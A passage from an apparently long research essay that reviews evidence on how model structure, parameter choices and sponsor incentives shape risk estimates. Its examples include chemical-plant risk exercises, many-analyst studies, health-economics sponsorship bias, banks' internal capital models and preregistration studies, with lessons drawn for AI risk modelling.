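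Lauridsen and colleagues wanted to find out how much of the remaining difference between the teams' results came from model structure and how much from input data. They could not run every team's model on the same inputs, because the teams had broken the accidents down into different sets of events that overlapped only in part. They could quantify the differences in parameters but only describe the differences in structure. Even the parameter differences came partly from judgment, because teams sometimes took different failure rates from the same data source.

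The truck arm is the clearest example of a structural choice affecting an estimate. One team divided the arm's failure into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Its estimate was 350 times the next highest. Without that team, the estimates would have spanned a factor of 40 instead of 14,000. The team may have been wrong, or it may have been the only one to account properly for trucks driving off with the hose attached.

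The teams also disagreed about the consequences of an accident. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all its contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed 40% of the roof would fail. For the same unfavourable weather, estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important of a dozen or so sources of uncertainty.

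These differences would have changed decisions. Planners in some countries restrict building where a resident's annual chance of dying in an accident exceeds one in 100,000. One team estimated the average radius of the restricted zone at 125 metres and another at 1,310 metres, which covers about 110 times as much land.

The teams agreed on other questions. They all found that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit on accidents with many deaths, although the coordinators had made this likely by inventing a dense population nearby. Once they used the common assumptions, all six teams ranked the ship unloading arm as the most likely of the eleven accidents, even though their estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of 620. A modeller who wants to know which safeguard to improve first may therefore have less room to tune the model than one who must decide whether the total risk is below a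 limit.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Giving every team the same data isolates the effect of analytical choices more cleanly. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly in the opposite direction, to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

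Elliot Gould and colleagues ran a larger version, with 174 teams and two ecological datasets, in *Same Data, Different Analysts* (2025). Most analyses of the first dataset indicated that blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, but the size of the effect varied from large to almost nothing, and a few analyses pointed the other way. The second dataset concerned grass cover and eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the results were statistically significant in one direction or the other.

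Neither study found a good way to tell from an analysis whether its result would be unusual. Silberzahn and colleagues found that the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences, and neither did other analysts' ratings of their work. In the ecology study, peer reviewers' ratings did not identify the unusual results either. Expert review alone may therefore miss a risk model whose structure was chosen for its result, because that structure could look as respectable as the others.

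The teams in these studies still had much less freedom than a risk modeller. The data ruled out many answers, and analysts could check whether a model fitted them. Without a dataset, someone must also supply the inputs, which differ from one structure to another. The highest odds ratio in the red card study was 3.3 times the lowest, while the median factor for accident frequencies in ASSURANCE was 44, even after the teams had agreed on basic facts. The comparison is loose because the quantities are different, but estimates are likely to vary more when there are fewer data to constrain them.

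### Predictions made before the results were known

In the exercises described so far, nobody could tell which team was right. The International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study added an outside check by comparing methods with data. Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make a mistake at a critical moment, such as failing to isolate a leak in time. According to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*, earlier benchmarks mostly compared methods with each other.

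Licensed control room crews worked through simulated emergencies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts then predicted how the crews had performed, without seeing the results. The organisers had defined thirteen possible failures in advance, nine in scenarios with a steam generator tube rupture and four in scenarios with a loss of feedwater. Every team received the same description of the crews, the procedures and the simulator, and saw the answers to any questions the other teams asked. Forester, Dang and colleagues (2014) give the final account in *The International HRA Empirical Study*.

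*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, which summarises the study, reports that the calculated and experimental results differed by "close to three digits", almost a factor of 1,000. Analysts underestimated the chance of failure in one accident scenario and overestimated it in another case, so no single correction factor would have fixed the predictions. According to the same summary, the depth of the analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience because the methods gave too little guidance.

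The data could expose only large errors. If ten crews face a task and none fails, the true failure probability could still plausibly be as high as about 26%. That result makes a prediction of 50% look wrong, but it is little help in choosing between predictions of one in 100 and one in 1,000. This may be partly why the organisers also compared the teams' qualitative analysis with what happened. *Quantitative results of the HRA empirical study*, by Dang, Massaiu and colleagues, describes both kinds of comparison.

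These comparisons were informative because the analysts committed to their predictions before seeing the results. Human reliability methods require the analyst to judge factors such as stress, time pressure and the quality of the procedures. An analyst who knew that most crews had struggled with a scenario could have rated the stress a little higher and matched the result, without feeling that this was cheating. Since the analysts did not know the results, a wrong prediction was evidence of a problem with the method or with how the team had applied it. No public registry was needed, because the organisers held the results and could keep them from the analysts.

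With one exception, each method had only one team using it, so it was harder to tell whether an unusual prediction came from the method or the team. A follow-up study with crews from a US plant assigned at least two teams to each method. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers both studies and compares teams that used the same method.

AI risk modellers could copy this design for parts of their models. A team could predict how often an AI system will gain administrator rights on a test network and seal the prediction before anyone runs the test. This would check one of the five steps in the invented cyber-attack model, but it would not check the number of attackers or the decision to have five steps.

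### When splitting a question into parts helps

Most of the structures discussed so far assume that experts give better answers about parts than about the whole. Psychologists have tested this assumption on quantities with known values. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports an early experiment with 151 people, in which those who answered in parts made better judgments, especially on subjects they knew little about.

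MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found in *Judgmental Decomposition* that the benefit was less general. They randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or in parts that the researchers then multiplied. Six quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the US each year, were in the millions or billions, and people were very unsure about them. The other four, such as the annual number of immigrants from Argentina, were around 4,000 or less. The researchers measured error as the ratio between the estimate and the correct figure, so an error of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the correct figure.

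For the six large quantities, the median error was about 27 with direct estimates and 8.5 with decomposition. Decomposition cut the error for car accidents from 93 to 1.9. For the four smaller quantities, decomposition raised the median error from about 3.4 to 10.5. The error for Argentine immigrants rose from 4.9 to 47. The paper's headline figures, a reduction by "a factor of 19.78" and an increase of 458%, are differences between error ratios. The medians themselves changed by about a factor of three in each direction.

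MacGregor and Armstrong explain the pattern with three conditions, which are hard to check. The total should be difficult to estimate, the parts should be easier, and the errors in the parts should not all point the same way. The immigration question did not meet the second condition. One of its parts was the US population, which the researchers had expected people to know, but the typical answer was off by a factor of almost two. The third condition matters because errors multiply. If experts overrate each step of the invented attack by 20%, answering 0.72 when the truth is 0.6, the expected damage comes out at $193 million instead of $78 million.

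The annual damage from AI-assisted attacks is large and uncertain, which favours decomposing the estimate into steps. It is less clear whether cybersecurity experts know the steps better than the total. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking a pilot group both ways, and using the direct question if its answers agree with one another more closely than the estimates of the parts and the recombined totals do. A risk modelling team could do this before fixing its structure. But people can agree on an answer of the wrong size, and the test would have failed on a question about car accidents, where the direct answers agreed more closely and were off by a factor of 93.

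Decomposition also does little to reduce overconfidence. In the 1994 experiment, people who answered directly expected 39% of their estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. With decomposition, the figures were 33% and 9%. Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students how long projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' estimated distributions, and dividing the projects into subtasks did not help. The students' ranges improved when the researchers prompted them to consider generous upper and lower limits, so the wording of a question may affect overconfidence more than the number of parts does.

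### How the number of branches shifts the answer

MacGregor and Armstrong tried only one decomposition for each quantity, so their results cannot show what happens when two modellers divide the same question differently. Other experiments have varied the decomposition. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes, that share should have risen to about 47%, but people largely forgot about the missing causes and put it at only 14%.

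People tend to give an event a higher total probability when its possible causes are listed separately. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students how likely a randomly chosen death was to have a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Students who estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave answers that added up to 73%. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people also tend towards giving each listed option the same probability. The number of options a modeller lists therefore influences the probabilities people estimate.

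The direction of the bias depends on how the structure combines the parts. If any one of several causes is enough, as with the four ways for the truck arm to fail, listing more causes tends to raise the overall estimate. If an attack needs every step to succeed, adding steps tends to lower it. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post that reviews the research, cites several writers who argue that multiplying a chain of probabilities reliably underestimates the chance of the event. There is little evidence for or against their claim.

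The invented model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the true chance of a successful attempt is 0.078, so the correct expected damage is $78 million however many steps the attack is divided into. Suppose also that experts, asked whether a step will succeed or fail, answer halfway between the true probability and 0.5. If the modeller divides the attack into two equally difficult steps, the true probability of each is 0.28, the experts answer 0.39, and the estimated damage is $152 million. With five steps, the experts answer 0.55 instead of 0.6, and the estimate is $50 million. With ten steps, they answer 0.64 instead of 0.77, and the estimate is $11 million.

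The strength of that pull is an assumption, and real experts may be less biased about steps they know well. A team can check for the problem by giving half its panel a coarse version of the attack and the other half a detailed version, then comparing the totals. It should decide what to do about a disagreement before seeing the totals, because afterwards it will know which version gives the more convenient number.

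## Evidence of tuned models in health economics and banking

Unlike most of the people in those experiments, drug companies and banks often stand to gain from a particular answer. Insurers are more likely to cover a drug that looks like good value, and a bank whose loans look safe needs less money from its shareholders. Both fields have produced so many model results that researchers can check whether modellers with a stake in the result tend to get the answer they want.

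### Cost-effectiveness ratios

Health economists compare a new treatment with an existing one by dividing the extra cost by the extra health, which gives the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health as less. Analysts commonly compare the ratio with a threshold of $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000 per QALY and consider the treatment good value if its ratio is below the threshold.

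Suppose a new drug costs $10,000 more than the old one and adds 0.05 QALYs for each year its effect lasts. The trial followed patients for two years, so it can't show whether the effect lasts longer. A modeller who counts only those two years gets a gain of 0.1 QALYs, at $100,000 per QALY. One who assumes the effect lasts five years gets 0.25 QALYs, at $40,000 per QALY.

Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, took 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021 from a registry at Tufts. Drug, device and biotechnology companies had paid for all or part of 2,437 of them. About 78% of the sponsored analyses reported a ratio below $50,000, against 65% of the rest. Xie and Zhou then adjusted for the disease, the region, the type of treatment and several features of the study design. The odds of a ratio below $50,000 were 2.06 times as high for sponsored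 analyses, and the figure was 2.95 for the $100,000 threshold and 3.34 for $150,000. (Odds are the chance of falling below the threshold divided by the chance of not doing so, so an odds ratio of 2 does not mean "twice as likely".)

In 5,877 analyses the new treatment was both more effective and more expensive. Among these, the sponsored ratios were 33% lower (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). A gap of that size would reduce a ratio of $70,000 to $47,000, a factor of only 1.5. We would expect it if every sponsor had picked the lower of two independent models whose results varied with a standard deviation of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. It could also mean that most sponsors did nothing and a minority tuned their models heavily.

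Xie and Zhou list several earlier reviews that found more favourable results when industry paid for the study, including Bell and colleagues' *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (2006). In that review, 68% of published ratios were below $50,000 and 21% were above $100,000, close to the later figures of about 70% and 20%. Xie and Zhou infer that unfavourable analyses tend to go unpublished. The distribution alone is weak evidence for this, because companies may drop products that look like poor value, or set a price that brings the ratio under a known threshold.

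### Other explanations for the sponsorship gap

If companies shelve analyses with high ratios, the published ones will look better even if nobody has changed a model. Xie and Zhou say the true sponsorship bias could therefore be worse than they measured. But shelving would then explain some of the gap that might otherwise be attributed to tuning. Fixing each model's structure in advance would not stop companies from shelving analyses, although a public list of every model started would help.

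Companies may also sponsor analyses mainly of products they expect to do well, and adjusting for the disease and the type of treatment does not rule this out. A new drug also looks better when it is compared with a weak alternative. Xie and Zhou could not judge whether each analysis used a suitable alternative, because the registry does not record that.

The best evidence against both explanations is that the gap was statistically significant in analyses that used a model, but not in those using patient data collected alongside a clinical trial. Better products should look better in both kinds of analysis, and a company can shelve either kind. Xie and Zhou suggest that trial registration has made trial-based analyses more reliable. Another possible cause is that someone analysing a trial has fewer choices to make, and the comparison can't separate the two.

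The gap was significant even among analyses that scored above 3 on the registry's seven-point quality scale. This fits the finding from the red card and ecology studies that reviewers' ratings did not pick out unusual results.

It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from structure. The registry records two structural choices, the time horizon and the perspective (whether the analysis counts costs to society as a whole or only to, say, the insurer). Sponsored analyses used a lifetime horizon slightly more often, 44% against 41%, and a societal perspective less often, 13% against 19%. Xie and Zhou note that official guidelines usually recommend a lifetime horizon and the payer's perspective, so sponsors may have followed the guidelines more closely. The 33% gap remained after adjustment for these choices. The remaining gap could come from structural choices the registry does not record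 or from parameters, and Xie and Zhou cite earlier work in which sponsored studies tended to use inputs that favoured the product.

### The call for a model registry

Sampson and Wrightson (2017), in *Model Registration*, give four reasons why a modeller has more room to distort a result than someone analysing a single trial. The modeller can take parameters from many studies, with particular latitude over costs. The modeller also chooses the perspective, which determines which costs and benefits are relevant. Many models extend a short trial's results over a patient's lifetime, which can amplify a small bias. Every model also simplifies the world through assumptions, any of which might change the answer. Apart from the selection of parameters, these choices are mostly structural.

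Sampson and Wrightson called for a public registry that would hold every version of every model. Other researchers had called for one in 2010, but nothing came of it. Volunteers would first enter existing models. Journals, funders and the agencies that assess treatments could later require modellers to register in advance. The first stage would have helped people find earlier models and compare versions, but it could not have shown what a modeller had planned before seeing a result.

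Diabetes modellers began comparing their models in 2000, when two groups met at Mount Hood in Oregon to run the same simulations. By 2018 the meetings had grown to 13 modelling teams. Before each meeting, the organisers send out instructions and each team submits its results, along with any extra assumptions it had to make. *The Challenge of Transparency and Validation in Health Economic Decision Modelling* (Kent, Becker and colleagues, 2019) describes the network's registry, which at that time contained non-technical descriptions of the models, with links to technical ones. The network also planned to have teams run every new version of a model on a fixed set of reference simulations, so that outsiders could see when a revision had changed the results. A team with an AI risk model could do this with little effort by keeping one standard scenario and publishing the total for it with each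 version.

Participation in the diabetes registry was voluntary, and Kent and colleagues expected only some of the models to be registered. They knew of no comprehensive registry for health economics and only a few for single diseases. They also thought preregistering every analysis plan was less feasible for models than for trials. Trial registries had succeeded with public funding and journal editors who required registration, and the diabetes registry had neither. In *Transparency in decision modelling*, Sampson, Arnold and colleagues (2019) discussed registration as one of several forms of transparency, alongside open-source models and peer review, but chose not to argue for or against transparency. Two years after the call, diabetes had a registry of model descriptions, but no one in the field had tested whether registering models in advance would narrow the sponsorship gap.

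### How banks' models set their capital requirements

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Under the international Basel standards, the basic requirement is 8% of the bank's assets, with each asset multiplied by a risk weight. An ordinary corporate loan used to have a weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 million needed €8 million of capital. From 2007, the Basel II rules let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula set by regulators converts this probability into a weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates other inputs, such as how much it would lose after a default.

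Regulators had therefore fixed the part of the structure that combined the estimates, but banks still designed the models that produced them. Lower estimates reduced the capital banks had to hold.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new approach. Those banks switched one loan portfolio at a time, over several years, as supervisors approved the models. In the meantime, a company could have loans from two of these banks, one where the estimated default probability already affected capital requirements and one where it did not yet. For the same company in the same year, the estimated default probability was 22% to 29% lower where it affected capital requirements.

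This comparison rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that the approved portfolios contained safer companies. The default records are also evidence against it. The average reported probability of default was 1.8% for loans under the new approach and 2.6% for loans still waiting to move to it, but the loans under the new approach defaulted more often in each year from 2008 to 2012.

At the median reported probability of 0.38%, correcting an understatement of this size would raise the capital for €100 million of unsecured lending from €5.2 million to about €6 million. Under the formula, capital rises most steeply with reported probability for the safest loans, so understating their risk reduces required capital the most. Banks also understated risk most for these loans. For the 25% of loans with the lowest reported probabilities, they reported an average of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted.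 Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the formula had used actual default rates.

The banks charged higher interest on loans under the new approach, even to the same company in the same year. This suggests that they knew these loans were riskier and had not just misjudged the risk, as they might have in a financial crisis. However, the researchers could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from low estimates, also reported lower default probabilities. All these results concern parameters, since the default probability is an input to the regulator's formula. But a bank could have lowered that probability through the structure of its own model.

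### Different banks' estimates for the same loan

Large loans often come from a group of banks, each of which reports its own estimate of the borrower's default probability. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared such estimates from 15 banks for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital relative to their risk-weighted assets tended to report lower probabilities. The difference between low-capital and high-capital banks, averaged over a portfolio, was as much as one percentage point.

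A stable attitude to risk can't explain the low estimates from low-capital banks, because the pattern also appeared within individual banks as their capital rose and fell. Plosser and Santos still found it after allowing for how many of the loans each bank had joined, which would matter if low-capital banks joined only the loans they considered unusually safe. The pattern was weaker for loans to listed companies, where public information leaves less room for judgment. Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates with each other rather than with actual defaults, so their results can't show that the low estimates were wrong.

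Much of the variation between banks' risk estimates probably has nothing to do with tuning. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave widely different default probabilities for the same loans, but only a few were systematically above or below the median. More banks differed systematically in their estimates of the loss after a default. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, attribute disagreement about the same loans partly to differences between credit models, as well as to incentives and private information. A single low estimate is therefore little evidence of tuning, and the evidence comes instead from estimates that fall when a bank has more to gain from a low one.

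### Under-reported trading risk

Banks also hold capital against trading losses. They report a "value at risk", the daily loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Days with a larger loss are called exceptions, and an accurate model should average 0.63 of them in a quarter of about 63 trading days. The capital requirement is a multiple of the value at risk, and the multiple rises once a bank has had five exceptions in a year.

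*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly reports from large US, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter (days when losses exceeded the bank's own value-at-risk estimate), close to what an accurate model would produce. But the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital was followed by 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter.

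A bank whose models fail in a crisis may also lose capital in that crisis, which could produce the pattern even if no bank under-reported deliberately. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at the rule about five exceptions. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank just past the limit already faces much of the extra scrutiny and so has less to lose by under-reporting. Banks just above the limit had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Worse models could explain some difference, but model quality is unlikely to change so abruptly at the limit.

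Most of this evidence is about the size of the reported number. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, looked at how 17 large banks built their models between 2002 and 2019, which makes theirs the most direct evidence about structure. They examined three choices, and their most conservative estimates are these:

- Banks that simulated many possible market movements (the Monte Carlo method) reported about 10% more risk than banks that used other methods, such as replaying past movements.
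- Banks that calculated a one-day loss and scaled it up to the required ten days reported about 13% more than banks that modelled ten days directly.
- Banks that used more than the required minimum of one year of data reported about 50% more.

If these effects multiply, a bank that takes the lower option each time will report a little over half the risk of one that takes the higher option, and the rules allow both. Banks with little capital were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside turbulent periods, the looser models did not lead to frequent exceptions, so the penalty for exceptions would seldom have deterred banks from using them. However, banks chose their own methods, so some of the difference in reported risk may reflect what they traded.

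### What approval in advance did not prevent

Before approving a credit model, German supervisors required the bank to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and then they examined the model. After approval, the bank needed permission to move loans out of the portfolio or alter the model, and it had to validate the model every year.

Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched to the new approach. The problem was mainly in new lending. Estimates fell further short of actual default rates for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Approval had fixed the model's structure but not its parameters, and some of its inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, are matters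 of judgment. Staff could therefore lower the estimate by leaving out bad news, without changing the model.

Even without tuning, new loans could default more often than a bank's model predicts. Every model overrates some companies and underrates others, and a bank will tend to lend to the companies its model overrates because it offers them its best terms. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this "winner's curse", although the higher interest rates suggest that it isn't the whole explanation.

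A bank could also tune a model before submitting it. Supervisors usually compared the average estimate for a portfolio with its average default rate, and banks knew this. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have a true default probability of 0.2% and the other half 3%. A model that gives 0.1% and 3.1% has the correct average of 1.6%, so it passes. But it also reduces the bank's capital requirement, because required capital rises much faster with default probability for the safe half. Behn and colleagues consider this kind of tuning consistent with the large understatement for the safest loans. It can't fully explain the low estimates, since they were too low on average as well.

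None of these studies documents a bank trying several models and submitting the most convenient one, so the evidence for tuning before approval is indirect. Banks had to use a model for three years before asking for approval. This was a sensible check on the model's quality, but it also gave banks an opportunity to tune, because they had seen the model's estimates before they applied. Some of the banks that Plosser and Santos studied were still waiting for approval, and they already had a reason to prefer methods that would later give them a low capital requirement.

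Registration has the same weakness, because a model's owner may have spent months adjusting it before the time stamp. An AI developer assessing its own system could do this too. Preventing it requires fixing the structure before the estimates exist or keeping a record of earlier versions.

Researchers eventually caught the banks' errors because borrowers defaulted and trades lost money. Even so, supervisors struggled because they examined hundreds of models one at a time, and each had too few defaults to prove that it was biased.

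### Limiting the benefit of a low estimate

Regulators can also make tuning less profitable. The final Basel III package, agreed in 2017, includes an "output floor". As Mariathasan and colleagues describe it, a bank's own models can't reduce its risk weights below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. For unsecured corporate loans with a standard weight of 100%, the minimum capital is therefore 5.8% of the loan (72.5% of 8%).

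The table applies that floor to the German loans, which Behn and colleagues divided into four equal groups by reported default probability. The last column is a hypothetical calculation that applies the floor to each group separately. All requirements are percentages of the unsecured loan amount.

| Reported default probability | Requirement from reported probabilities | Requirement from actual defaults | Requirement with the floor |
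|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 1.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 3.9 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 6.7 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Above 1.1% | 13.5 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

The floor corrects most of the error for the safest loans, where the error was largest, and about half of it for the next group. It corrects none of the error for the other two. A floor on a bank's total requirement would have less effect than the table suggests, because the high requirements for risky loans would offset the low ones for safe loans.

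A floor works whether a bank tuned its model before or after approval, and nobody has to prove that it did. But it penalises banks whose loans really are very safe. Once a bank reaches the floor, a safer loan no longer reduces its capital requirement, so it has a reason to choose riskier loans that pay more interest. Critics had made the same complaint about the fixed weights that internal models replaced. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed going further and ending the use of internal models for credit risk at large US banks.

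An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule that lets a low risk estimate reduce the safeguards a developer needs, but only to a set minimum. Bank regulators could set their floor as a percentage of the result of a standard calculation they already had. AI risk has no agreed standard calculation, so an AI regulator would have to specify the minimum safeguards directly.

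## What preregistration has changed in research that adopted it

German supervisors approved banks' credit models in advance, and the banks still reported risks that were too low. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have used preregistration long enough for others to check whether it worked better. These comparisons are all observational, so the researchers who preregistered may have differed from the rest in other ways.

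### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Investigators registered all 25 trials published from 2000 onwards before publishing them, but none of the 30 published earlier. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the earlier trials (57%) but only 2 of the later ones (8%).

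Anyone registering a trial has to name its main outcome. Before 2000, investigators could measure several outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

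Some other explanations for the drop in successes don't fit well. Kaplan and Irvin found publications for 88% of the trials they looked for, so hidden failures probably don't account for the high early success rate. About 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later treatments were not held to a tougher comparison. Going by Kaplan and Irvin's list, the main outcome was a measurement such as blood pressure or artery width in 16 of the earlier trials but only four of the later ones, and it is easier to lower blood pressure than to prevent deaths. But among the trials that counted illnesses or deaths, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

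The same list gives a reason to doubt that registration caused the whole change. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before the ClinicalTrials.gov registry opened in 2000, so many investigators probably registered partway through. That could have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it is a weaker commitment than registering before the first patient enrols. Routine care for heart patients had also improved, which left less for new treatments to add, and the institute had become much more involved in running its trials. Since registration arrived for all the trials at once, nobody can separate its effect from the effects of these other changes. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show cause.

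*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such effect in cancer research. Registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the new drug as unregistered ones, even after adjustment for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. This may be because sponsors were quicker to register the trials they expected to succeed.

### Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration in psychology

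A Registered Report is an article that a journal reviews and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

The difference is very large, but preregistration is only one possible cause. Journals that promise publication in advance can't reject a study for a null result, so they will publish more null results even if researchers tune their analyses as much as before. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

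Ordinary preregistration does not guarantee publication, as Registered Reports do, and its record is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had won a badge or prize for preregistration with similar studies that had not been preregistered. The preregistered studies reported just as many positive results, and their effects were no smaller. They did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect. Planning in advance may have improved the studies without making their results less favourable. The contrast with Registered Reports suggests that outside review and guaranteed publication have more effect than preregistration alone, although the two comparisons used different samples of studies.

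Critics such as MacEachern and Van Zandt expect preregistration to make researchers less creative. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. This is some evidence against the critics, but the study concerns experiments, where exploration is less central than in modelling.

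### Registration with and without an analysis plan

Economists can register a trial with the American Economic Association by giving a few basic details. They can also attach a full analysis plan, and about half do. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could therefore study registration and analysis plans separately. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had an analysis plan.

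"P-hacking" means tuning an analysis until its result is statistically significant. If economists do this, more of their results should just reach significance than just miss it. Brodeur and colleagues found that results near the 5% threshold were about as likely to be significant in registered trials as in unregistered ones. They also estimated that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one if the trial was registered, and 1.67 times as likely if it was not.

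Pre-analysis plans made more difference than registration alone. Among results close to the significance threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in registered trials with a plan than in those without one. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to appear as insignificant ones in trials with a plan, compared with 2.09 times in trials without.

These figures are weaker support for plans than they first appear. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis, and they found no difference at the 10% threshold. Trials with a plan were also no less likely to have barely significant results than unregistered trials. The 10-point gap may therefore be due more to the trials registered without a plan, whose researchers perhaps did only the minimum that a journal required. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as preregistered if it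 was registered before it ended, and only 29 articles reported trials registered before they started.

Many of the registrations were vague. An author might name the main outcome as "health outcomes", which covers almost anything, instead of a specific measure such as "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention, and in eight articles no estimates matched the registration. The share of matching estimates was slightly higher for vague registrations (74%) than for specific ones (68%), presumably because a vague description is easier to match. Specific registrations were not clearly associated with less p-hacking either, so the evidence that detail helps is mixed.

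### How closely researchers follow their plans

In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) compared articles with their registered plans, covering all 23 that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Of the articles' 38 plans, 11 were unusable, four because the researchers could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because they lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

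That left 27 studies. Two followed their plans in every respect that Claesen and colleagues checked, and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12 studies).

It is hard to tell from this how biased the results were. Some deviations were trivial. One team had planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake and reported the error. Claesen and colleagues also counted typing errors in a plan as deviations, but they gave authors the benefit of the doubt whenever a vague plan was compatible with the article, so they had the fewest opportunities to find deviations from the vaguest plans. Some deviations improve a study, so Gould, Jones and colleagues, in *But I can’t preregister my research*, want modellers to register planned changes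 in stages.

Larger checks have found the same problems. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked methodological detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis in which only 15 of 92 published studies had fully followed their preregistrations.

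Leaving out a registered hypothesis is more serious than testing one more child than planned, because readers may never learn that the hypothesis failed. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies they assessed omitted at least one hypothesis. A team that registers five risk models and publishes one creates the same problem, though a reader who looks up the registration can see what is missing.

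Even advocates of preregistration have misreported their own use of it. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* claiming that new findings in social psychology replicate well when researchers use preregistration, large samples and other rigorous practices. The journal retracted it in 2024. The team had written that all their analyses were preregistered, but the ones behind the main claim were not. The editors were also concerned that the team had chosen measures and analyses after seeing the data. Protzko and colleagues accepted the first point but disputed the other criticisms. Even without these problems, the paper could not have isolated the effect of preregistration, because every finding it examined came from studies that used all the practices together.

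### Registering a study before the language model exists

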